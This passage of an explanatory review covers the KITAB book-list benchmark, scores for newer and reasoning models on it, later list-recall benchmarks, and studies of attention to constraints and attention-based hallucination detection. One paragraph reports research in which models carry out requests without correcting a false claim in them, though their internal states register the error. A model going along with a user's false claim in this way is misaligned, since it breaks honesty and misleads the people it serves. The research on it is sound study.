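With the book list, the gap is even larger for GPT-3.5, at 80% satisfied for first-letter constraints and 16% for last-letter constraints. Abdin and colleagues attribute the difference to the planning that last-letter constraints require. A model writes a title from left to right, so it can meet a first-letter constraint immediately, but to meet a last-letter constraint it has to choose a title whose ending is still several tokens away.

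This explanation fits the no-context condition better than the with-context one, where the prompt contains complete titles and the model only has to pick some of them. Another possible reason is that models know less about the later letters of a token. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) asked four models of around 7 billion parameters to spell out single tokens. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time, and accuracy fell with each later position, though it stayed above 70% through the fifth letter. For three of the models, a small classifier identified the first letter from the token's initial vector with more than 80% accuracy but did worse on later letters. Hiraoka and Inui did not test GPT-4 or book titles, so the link to KITAB is a guess.

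GPT-4 judges the last letter of a single title correctly 80% of the time, but when it selects titles from a full list, 69% of its selections end in the wrong letter. Part of this gap arises because few titles qualify. When only two titles out of 31 do, even a small error rate on the other 29 can produce more wrong titles than right ones. A model that judged each title separately with 80% accuracy would wrongly accept about six of the 29.

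### When the model writes its own list

The self-context condition tests whether a list of the author's books still helps when the model writes the list itself. In GPT-4's lists, 42% of the titles were irrelevant, compared with 47% in GPT-3.5's. Selecting from these lists lowered the shares to 33% and 44%, still well above the 26% and 20% for answering directly.

In one example, the query was for titles starting with "v" by Russell Humke Fitzgibbon, who wrote about Latin American politics. The only correct answer is *Visual Outline of Latin American History*. GPT-4 listed two titles about the Vatican, then four about the Catholic Church under various authoritarian regimes. Fitzgibbon wrote none of the six, and the last four don't start with "v". In another example, GPT-4 listed a few plausible McCulley titles, then a long run of invented ones about a "Crimson Clown", ending in repeated nonsense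 words.

Abdin and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes invent titles that will later meet the constraint. The prompt makes this easier because it states the constraint before asking for the full list. Revealing the constraint only after the model had finished the list would show how much this order matters. The models would probably still list some irrelevant titles, since they produced many in the all-books condition, which has no book constraint.

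### Popularity and constrainedness

Irrelevant titles are common for authors with up to about 10 site links on Wikidata. Above that, the rate drops sharply and then stays roughly flat, so the models do little better on very famous authors than on moderately known ones. The researchers conjecture that a model starts to memorize an author's books only after the author has appeared a certain number of times in its training data, but they have no direct evidence for this.

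Satisfaction, completeness and the all-correct rate did not clearly improve with an author's popularity, but accuracy on the basketball questions in "Attention Satisfies" rose steadily with a player's fame. One difference is that every player has one birth year, while a famous author may have more books to list. The KITAB researchers did not separate the effect of popularity from that of the number of books.

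As constrainedness rose, meaning that a smaller share of the author's books qualified, GPT-4 did worse on most types of constraint but better on those involving last letters and city names. Abdin and colleagues say they cannot fully explain these exceptions.

For city names, queries with no valid answer may be part of the reason. KITAB has one city-name query for each author, and many authors have probably never put a city in a title. For those authors, the query has κ = 1 and the correct response is an empty list. GPT-4's all-correct rate on city names is 31% both with and without the book list. Without the list, its rate on every other constraint type is 11% or lower. This would make sense if the scoring counts empty answers as correct and GPT-4 often gives them. The paper doesn't report these queries separately or explain how it scores an empty list.

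### Two book constraints

Both models did worse on queries with two book constraints, where a title has to meet both to count as satisfied:

| | GPT-4, no-context | GPT-4, with-context | GPT-3.5, no-context | GPT-3.5, with-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 31% | 0% | 35% | 1% |
| Satisfied | 34% | 54% | 15% | 40% |
| Unsatisfied | 35% | 46% | 50% | 60% |
| Completeness | 13% | 52% | 12% | 36% |
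| All-correct | 6% | 19% | 0% | 7% |

Last-letter constraints, the hardest type, appear in 38% of the two-constraint queries but only 6% of the one-constraint queries, so some of the drop reflects a harder mix of constraints rather than the extra constraint itself. A fairer comparison would add a second constraint to each one-constraint query.

### Label errors and limits

To estimate how often KITAB wrongly marks a title as irrelevant, the team sampled 200 queries per model and searched the web for the titles marked irrelevant. In 5% of GPT-4's queries and 6% of GPT-3.5's, at least one of these titles was by the author but missing from Open Library. The effect on the irrelevance rate should be smaller, because a query counts toward these percentages even if only one of its titles was wrongly marked.

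An error of this size cannot explain irrelevance rates of 20% or more. But the check covered only one kind of mistake and did not estimate how many dates are wrong, how often the name detection fails, or how often the loose matching credits an author with an invented title. Wrong dates could be the most serious of these, since publication-year queries make up 37% of the one-constraint set.

KITAB also covers only books with English titles, and every writer in it has at least ten works on Wikidata. The 2023 results cover only two models, both from OpenAI. Abdin and colleagues suggest that the method could work for films, restaurants or research papers, but they did not test this. They also chose not to let the models write code, although a short program could check first letters, last letters and word counts almost perfectly. The with-context scores measure how well GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 filter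 a list without code, and a product that let them run code could do much better on those constraints.

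## Newer models on KITAB and later work on attention, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, a Microsoft team that included Besmira Nushi ran KITAB on nine models from five developers. The tests were part of Microsoft's *Eureka ML Insights*, an open-source framework for evaluating models. These are the results, in percent, for queries with one book constraint:

| Model | Satisfied, from memory | Satisfied, with book list | Completeness, from memory | Completeness, with book list | All-correct, with book list |
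|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3 | 87.4 | 20.6 | 68.9 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.5 | 84.4 | 18.7 | 65.1 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.3 | 74.5 | 9.8 | 61.3 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 84.7 | 20.3 | 69.2 | 31.4 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 47.0 | 75.2 | 23.3 | 69.2 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54.9 | 89.1 | 16.8 | 67.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.2 | 85.9 | 16.0 | 61.6 | 30.5 |
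| Llama 3 70B | 37.4 | 76.9 | 15.0 | 62.3 | 23.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 36.3 | 76.9 | 17.6 | 64.5 | 26.4 |

Models answering from memory barely improved on the 2023 results, in which 51% of GPT-4's titles were right and its completeness was 24%. The oldest model in the new table has the highest completeness. Models did get better at filtering a list they were given. Of the titles Llama 3.1 405B picked from the list, 11% broke the constraint, compared with 23% for the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

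In 2023, both models listed more irrelevant titles with self-context, where they first wrote their own list of the author's books. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two Llama 3.1 models listed fewer with self-context than without it. All nine models found more of the right books with self-context, though the gains were mostly small.

Last-letter constraints remained the hardest type, with or without the book list. New versions of a model improved most over old ones on last-letter and word-count constraints. Queries with two book constraints were still harder than those with one. The best satisfaction rate on two-constraint queries was 43.5% from memory (Llama 3.1 405B) and 73.1% with the list (Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

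An author's popularity affected all nine models in much the same way. The rate of irrelevant titles was high for authors with few site links, fell steeply up to about 20 links and then leveled off. The models performed similarly on well-known authors, but on authors with at most 10 links, GPT-4o and the Claude models gave the fewest irrelevant titles, and Llama 3.1 405B's rate was about 5 points higher than GPT-4o's.

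### Reasoning models

*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, April 2025) gave the next KITAB scores. Marah Abdin, Suriya Gunasekar and Nushi worked on both KITAB and this report. Phi-4 is a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. The team made Phi-4-reasoning by training Phi-4 further on more than 1.4 million prompts with long worked solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini, so that it writes out its reasoning at length before answering. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had an extra round of training on mathematics.

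The report gives KITAB's satisfaction rate as precision and its completeness as recall, and it covers only queries with one book constraint. All figures are percentages:

| | Phi-4 | Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, from memory | 19.3 | 23.2 | 27.6 | 37.9 | 53.7 |
| Recall, from memory | 8.2 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 20.3 |
| Precision, with book list | 88.5 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 84.7 |
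| Recall, with book list | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 69.2 |

With the book list, all three reasoning models beat GPT-4o on both measures. From memory, they do far worse. If ten of an author's books qualify, a recall of 4.2% means that the model averages fewer than one correct title for every two answers. KITAB's two settings therefore measure different abilities, and one can improve while the other declines, so a model can be very good at checking titles against a constraint and still recall hardly any.

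o3-mini is a reasoning model but is also sold as a small one, so comparing it with GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Phi-4 and the two reasoning models built from it are a better test because all three are the same size. When the models were given the list, the extra training raised precision by about 5 points and recall by about 7. When they answered from memory, it raised precision but lowered recall. One possible reason is that Abdin and colleagues favored training problems that need several steps over those that mainly test factual recall. They suggest that the models' small size may explain the weak results from memory.

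### Why completeness stays near 75%

With the book list in the prompt, precision rose from 75% for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 94% for o3-mini, but recall rose only from 69% to 76%. It seems odd that a model this good at rejecting wrong titles misses about a quarter of the right ones when all of them are in its prompt.

Errors in KITAB's answer keys probably explain part of this. The scoring allows word counts to be off by one, so a model that follows the instruction exactly can reach only 35% completeness in the Michael Scott example. In the 2024 results, word-count queries had among the highest satisfaction of any constraint type and among the lowest completeness, as would happen if models were listing only titles of the exact length.

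Word-count queries make up 20% of the one-constraint set. If 35% were the typical ceiling on them, a model that answered everything else perfectly would average about 87%. This is a rough estimate from one example, but such a ceiling would account for about half of the gap between o3-mini's 76% and a perfect score.

Queries about human and city names may account for more. With the list, the nine models' completeness on these queries was below 75%. The Microsoft team attributed this to a weakness in recognizing names, which is plausible, but the titles containing a name were labeled by software, and some labels may be wrong. Rescoring the existing answers with exact word counts and hand-checked names would show how much models can still improve.

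### Comparing scores across reports

The GPT-4o figures in the Phi-4-reasoning report are identical to those from 2024, and both reports used the same evaluation code, so their scores should be roughly comparable. Comparisons with the 2023 paper are riskier, especially for the all-correct rate:

| GPT-4's all-correct rate | 2023 paper | 2024 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| One book constraint, from memory | 8% | 2.1% |
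| One book constraint, with book list | 31% | 26.6% |
| Two book constraints, from memory | 6% | 5.9% |
| Two book constraints, with book list | 19% | 18.3% |

The two evaluations used different versions of GPT-4. Their figures are almost the same for queries with two constraints, but the newer figures are 4 to 6 points lower for queries with one constraint. Almost all the queries with no valid answer have one constraint. The most likely explanation is that queries with no valid answer were scored differently in the two evaluations, in which case the apparent decline would come from the scoring rather than from a change in GPT-4.

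Nobody appears to have published KITAB scores for models released in late 2025 or 2026, so evidence about them has to come from other benchmarks. Microsoft's site still describes 12 models, including some tested on images. KITAB-Bench is an unrelated test of reading Arabic documents.

### List answers from memory since 2025

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to KITAB. People wrote its 9,045 questions using Wikipedia tables, and each question has 3 to 10 correct items. Some questions ask for a plain list, such as the college teams that went undefeated between 2000 and 2024. Others also ask for details of each item, such as the team's record. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

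Of the 34 models, 31 were tested without extended reasoning, and GPT-5.4 scored highest among these, with 36.5 out of 100. It scored 44.5 on plain lists and 24.9 on lists with details. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.7 with reasoning, but the paper gives no score for it without reasoning, so it is unclear how much reasoning contributed. Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested both ways, gained only a little from reasoning, rising from 34.6 to 37.9.

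Putting the source Wikipedia page in the prompt helped far more. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 84.7 and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B's from 16.0 to 80.5. As on KITAB, the main difficulty seems to be producing the items from memory.

Longer lists make this worse. *MoNaCo* (2025), a benchmark of questions that draw on dozens of Wikipedia pages, includes 8,549 list questions averaging 16 answers each. GPT-4o's precision on these was 75% to 80%, but its recall fell sharply as the number of correct answers grew. On the benchmark's full questions, which combine many such lists, OpenAI's o3 did best from memory, with an F1 of 61.2, and GPT-5 scored 60.1. Supplying all the relevant documents raised the scores of the two models tested this way by only about 10 points, because they still had to combine so many facts.

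Low recall could mean that a model never stored the facts, or that it stored them but failed to retrieve them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding passage. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which reversed the fact by asking for its subject.

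By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. Obscure facts were the hardest to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages, but without reasoning it recalled only 63.3% of those it had stored.

If the same holds for books, some of the titles missing from KITAB answers may be stored in the model's parameters. The definitions widen the gap between stored and known facts, since a fact counts as stored after one success but as known only if the model passes all four questions. Calderon and colleagues tested single facts, which may be easier to retrieve than a complete list.

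Their finding that reasoning aids recall seems to conflict with Phi-4's results, though they tested much larger models and mostly compared the same model with reasoning on and off. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts, each with more than one documented answer. The best open-weight model gave every documented answer for only 52% of the questions. Reasoning raised this share a lot for some leading models but not for others.

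Free-form writing from memory is harder to grade. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had three models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles without looking anything up. In a random sample of claims from these articles, 68.4% were true and 30.5% could be neither confirmed nor refuted from Wikipedia and selected websites, which leaves about 1% shown to be false. KITAB's irrelevant titles raise the same problem, since a title missing from the catalogue may be invented, or real but obscure.

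### Does attention to a constraint affect the answer?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues left open whether weak attention to a constraint causes wrong answers. The direct test is to increase that attention and see whether the answers improve.

Several groups have increased models' attention to instructions. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) describes SpotLight, a method in which the user marks part of the prompt as important. As the model writes, SpotLight measures the share of attention going to the marked words and raises it if it is below a target. This consistently improved instruction following across four tasks and seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Because the method changes only the attention, this is good evidence that attention to an instruction affects whether a model follows it. The paper also warns that adding a fixed boost when attention is already adequate can spoil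 the output. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out a theory of when boosting helps and what its drawbacks are.

These experiments test instruction following, which mostly requires the model to act on words in the prompt. A question about an obscure player's birth year also requires a stored fact. Extra attention to the player's name cannot supply a fact the model never learned, but it might help with stored facts that are hard to retrieve. One could test this by applying a method like SpotLight to the players' names in the basketball questions.

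Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, measured models' attention to constraints without changing it. They gave models instructions with checkable conditions, such as a minimum word count, and compared direct answers with answers written after step-by-step reasoning. On IFEval, a set of 541 such prompts, reasoning lowered accuracy in 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed. The researchers used GPT-4o to mark the words that state each condition, then tracked the attention those words received while the model wrote its answer. The words generally received less attention after reasoning, which the researchers suggest may partly explain the drop in accuracy.

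One weakness of that explanation is that the share of attention going to the original instruction would tend to fall even if the model followed it correctly, because attention weights add up to 1 and a reasoning passage spreads them over hundreds more tokens. The model could also attend to a restatement of the condition in its own reasoning. Reasoning doesn't always hurt, either. Abdin and colleagues report that Phi-4's score on IFEval rose from 62.3% to 83.4% after its reasoning training, although training a model to reason is different from prompting it to.

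Evidence on factual recall itself is thinner, and it points the other way. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compares two models with 2.8 billion parameters trained on the same data: Pythia, which uses attention, and Mamba, which doesn't. Each correctly answered 3 of 200 questions about obscure facts, and both made factual errors on the same 182 questions. Such errors therefore don't require a faulty attention mechanism. But with scores this low, the test could not have detected a modest effect of attention on recall.

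The two designs did differ when the prompt contained a false statement. In one version of the test, the attention models repeated the falsehood 91% of the time on average, compared with 53% for Mamba-type models. Attention may therefore matter more for using text in the prompt than for recalling stored facts, which would fit the SpotLight results.

A model can also have the right information and fail to use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model could pick the right value from about 50 candidates. On questions the model got wrong, a simple classifier reading its final hidden state still identified the right value 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. A probe that reads hidden states may therefore find information that attention weights don't reveal. But the classifier was itself trained, so its success doesn't prove that the model could have used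 the same information.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that carry out a request without correcting a false claim in it, even though their hidden states register the error. When the models didn't correct the claim, their attention to it was about 0.6 times as strong in the early layers as when they did, and 2 to 2.3 times as strong in the late layers. Adding up attention over all layers, as in the basketball results in "Attention Satisfies", could hide a reversal like this. SAT Probe is less likely to miss it because it has a separate coefficient for each head in each layer.

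*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) raises doubts about what attention-based probes detect. It studies attention sinks, which are tokens that collect a disproportionate share of attention. It derives a mathematical link between sinks and the signals that earlier detectors use, and argues that those detectors depend on sinks without being designed to. SAT Probe could be affected too. If a sink takes 0.9 of a head's attention, at most 0.1 is left for all other tokens, including the constraint, so weak attention to a player's name might be a side effect of a strong sink.

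*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) finds that a few attention heads attend more strongly to the tokens just before the one being written when the answer is correct. Averaging over all heads largely hides this pattern. Using it to detect errors doesn't require knowing which words state a constraint. SAT Probe uses only attention to those words, so its scores cannot show whether attention to other words in the question would have predicted the errors just as well.
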